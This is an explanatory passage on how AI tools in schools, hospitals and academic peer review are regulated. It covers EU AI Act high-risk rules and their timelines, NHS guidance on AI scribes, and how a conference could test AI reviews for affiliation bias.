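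Most requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned or decide on admissions. An essay-marking tool would normally qualify, but a chatbot that only makes worksheets probably would not. In health, a system is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device that needs outside certification or when it helps triage emergency patients. A simple AI scribe may meet neither condition. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for possible bias and monitor the systems after sale. Schools and hospitals that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

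The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to education from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for education and August 2028 for medical devices. A school or hospital should confirm which timetable applies before relying on a supplier's legal duty to test.

Great Britain doesn't class a scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a visit for a clinician to review, according to Fox and colleagues. NHS England's guidance nevertheless requires organisations that adopt one to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own records regularly. It sets no standard method for calculating that rate, so suppliers' figures may not be comparable.

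Journals and conferences mostly regulate when reviewers may use a model, and the large machine-learning conferences have different rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors warns reviewers that confidentiality may prevent them from uploading a manuscript to an AI tool. A reviewer can follow these rules and still use a model that favours famous universities.

A conference that runs the model itself, as AAAI-26 did, is better placed to test for bias than any individual reviewer. It has every paper and every AI review, so it could add different affiliations to copies of the same papers and compare the reviews before sending any out.
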